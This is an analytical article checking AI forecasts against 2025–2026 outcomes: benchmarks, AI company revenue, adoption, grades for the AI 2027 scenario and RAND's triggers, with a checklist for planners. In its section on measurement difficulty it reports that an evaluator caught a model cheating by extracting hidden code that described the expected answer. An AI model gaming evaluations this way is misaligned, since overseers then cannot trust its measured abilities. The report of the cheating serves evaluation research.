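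Todd's own forecasts were also too low. As a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, he predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026. This was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year early. He thinks this was partly because he often set his forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it.

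Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

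Several of these misses may amount to one mistake, because the faster progress since 2024 raised scores on most tests at once. The period also favours forecasters who expected fast progress, and a stall in 2027 would make the cautious ones look better.

The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey did much better on capabilities. They had predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Several months after they made that forecast, Todd predicted a lower score for a date one year later. The respondents were not a typical group, since many had volunteered through a newsletter about AI and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 predicted 2025 no more accurately than those who expected it later, so an investor can't use one year of accurate forecasts to decide whose arrival date to trust.

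### Capability, revenue, adoption and jobs

The size of the error depends heavily on the subject of the forecast.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests), end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
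| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters, Todd) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2% | 0.6% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 (most forecasters, Todd) | Not large | Not large |

**Capability** forecasts were mostly too low, and they can go out of date quickly. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the LEAP panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete reliably. The record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours at the time. It more than doubled before the survey closed, passing the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that reliability. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

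Forecasts of AI progress on benchmarks have been too low for years. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined questions written for a 2019 project. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found that benchmark progress had beaten the forecasts, but that forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers had been too high.

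**Revenue** forecasts had the largest clear error in the 2025 survey. They were too low, which is the direction that matters most to investors. Part of the cause was the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Revenue forecasts can also be too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic were together at about $131 billion in the autumn.

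Adoption exceeded forecasts by less than two percentage points. The relative error was large, but about 94% of work tasks were still done without AI.

Forecasts of no large effect on employment have been correct so far, though that is an easy prediction to get right over 18 months. LEAP includes a more specific question about the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year of experience. The median expert expects that share to stay close to its current low.

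An investor who relied on benchmark forecasts alone would have been surprised by revenue, and would have been wrong to infer mass unemployment from its rise.

### Grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has been graded unusually thoroughly in public because its writers included many numbers in the story. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), sum up the pace of real progress relative to the scenario as a multiplier in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A multiplier of 1 means that a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as in the scenario.

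OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which gives a multiplier of roughly one-third. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and estimated an overall multiplier of about 0.65. Without the grouping, the average is 0.75 and the median 0.84, though they consider these figures less informative. They raised their estimate to about 0.75 in July, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, according to Todd, well above the $38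 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

The grades also depend on which projection graders use for comparison. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of one central version of the writers' model, but 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

Readers on the forum LessWrong graded the scenario more harshly in 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was 25 minutes at 80% reliability. One reply pointed out that the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of that year. Another said SWE-bench scores were well below the scenario's trend, at 75% instead of 85%, and that the best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out. Measured from 64%, models had made about half of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo start from 72%, which reduces the share to a fifth.

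The readers were right that progress in 2025 was behind schedule, but by May 2026 the time horizon had grown more than sevenfold, to over three hours.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Together, these estimates imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. A 4% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

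This may not have happened, though. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.3 times what it was.

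Banks, consultancies and large asset managers publish many AI scenarios, but none is known to have published a check of its own scenarios against outcomes. Such checks may exist, particularly in private reports to clients. The nearest example comes from a smaller investor, Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, who says in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) that each year's report includes predictions that are later graded. The successes he lists include a prediction that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. These predictions are of single events, though, and a list of successes doesn't show what share of the predictions came true.

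### RAND's two triggers in December 2026

Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make planners revise their assumptions about late arrival: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They also warn against letting such indicators trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

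AI probably hasn't met the software condition, but it is close. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach two-week tasks in March 2027 and four-week tasks around the end of June.

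Those dates may be too early for ordinary work, because the models still did worse than people on open-ended tasks that need judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Sarma and colleagues don't specify how often a model must succeed, or whether a tidy test project counts.

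The result for AI research is much less certain. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which is about half of what the condition requires, and work that Claude "led" under human supervision may not count as "substantially automated".

METR's estimates provide a rough check. In the simple formula used earlier, where AI does part of the research instantly, a speed-up of 1.3 times implies that AI does about 23% of the work, and 1.7 times implies about 41%. The true share could be higher because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers' work may have to speed up by more than 1.7 times to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If their work became twice as fast, the formula would give a share of exactly 50%.

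Self-reports are also inconclusive. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, Anthropic's employees estimated in April that AI made their coding about four times as fast, while a METR study of programmers found speed gains of only 4% to 20%. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

Outsiders also can't inspect much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that other developers wouldn't see it.

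Anthropic's own threshold for AI-driven acceleration is roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. Before it went public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Neither of RAND's conditions has clearly been met. But both could be met in 2027, so someone about to buy a 30-year asset on the assumption that human-level AI will arrive late should decide now what they would do if that happened so soon after the purchase.

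### Why checking is difficult

Vague wording can change what a number means. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute's report at first gave as the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Forecasts can also become impossible to score, as happened to those about persuasion when OpenAI dropped it from its risk ratings in 2025.

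Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to be much use in comparing them. The same thing is happening with FrontierMath, where the score has reached 94%. Sarma and colleagues also point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but did not disclose this until it announced a high score.

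Even a fresh test can give an unreliable result if the model cheats. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

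Long-range forecasts have the shortest track record, and skill at predicting next year's benchmarks may not carry over to predicting 2045. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions. They add that there is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

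Forecasting in general has a better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were consistently biased on some highly consequential subjects. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how much a software company would earn if human-level AI arrived in 2030, and it isn't yet clear how well AI does on those.

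Hindsight makes these checks less reliable, because people who know the result can pick the baseline, average or benchmark that suits them, often without noticing. To its credit, *AI 2027* published its figures, including the unflattering ones, but combining them still required a choice of method.

Finally, a forecast can change the thing it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of chips became a target for the whole industry because companies feared falling behind it. A forecast can also prompt people to stop it from coming true. Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same article calls for an industry-wide pause. If governments and companies agree to one, the outcome won't show whether the forecasts were right.

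### What to write down today

A planner can avoid many of these problems with a page of notes, dated and kept where nobody will edit it later. For the call-centre tenant, it might contain:

1. **The decision, and the alternative.** "We are signing a ten-year lease with a break after five years. Without the early-arrival scenario, we would have signed for ten years with no break."
2. **The event that matters, and who measures it.** "Software settles at least 60% of our calls without a person, according to our own phone records." This is easier to check than the arrival of human-level AI.
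3. **A probability and a date.** "30% by the end of 2028." If it happens, the Brier score is 0.49, and if it doesn't, 0.09. Capability, cost, adoption and staffing each need their own forecast.
4. **Today's reading and its source.** A stale starting figure contributed to the error in the 2025 revenue forecasts.
5. **The expected order of events.** For example, better software comes first, then a trial, then fewer new hires, then empty desks. If the desks empty before the software improves, something else is the cause.
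6. **The response.** "At 40% of calls, we stop hiring and the finance director reviews the lease within a month."
7. **What would cancel or replace the forecast.** A law might require human agents, or the company might change how it counts calls. The note should name a second measure in case the first one stops working.
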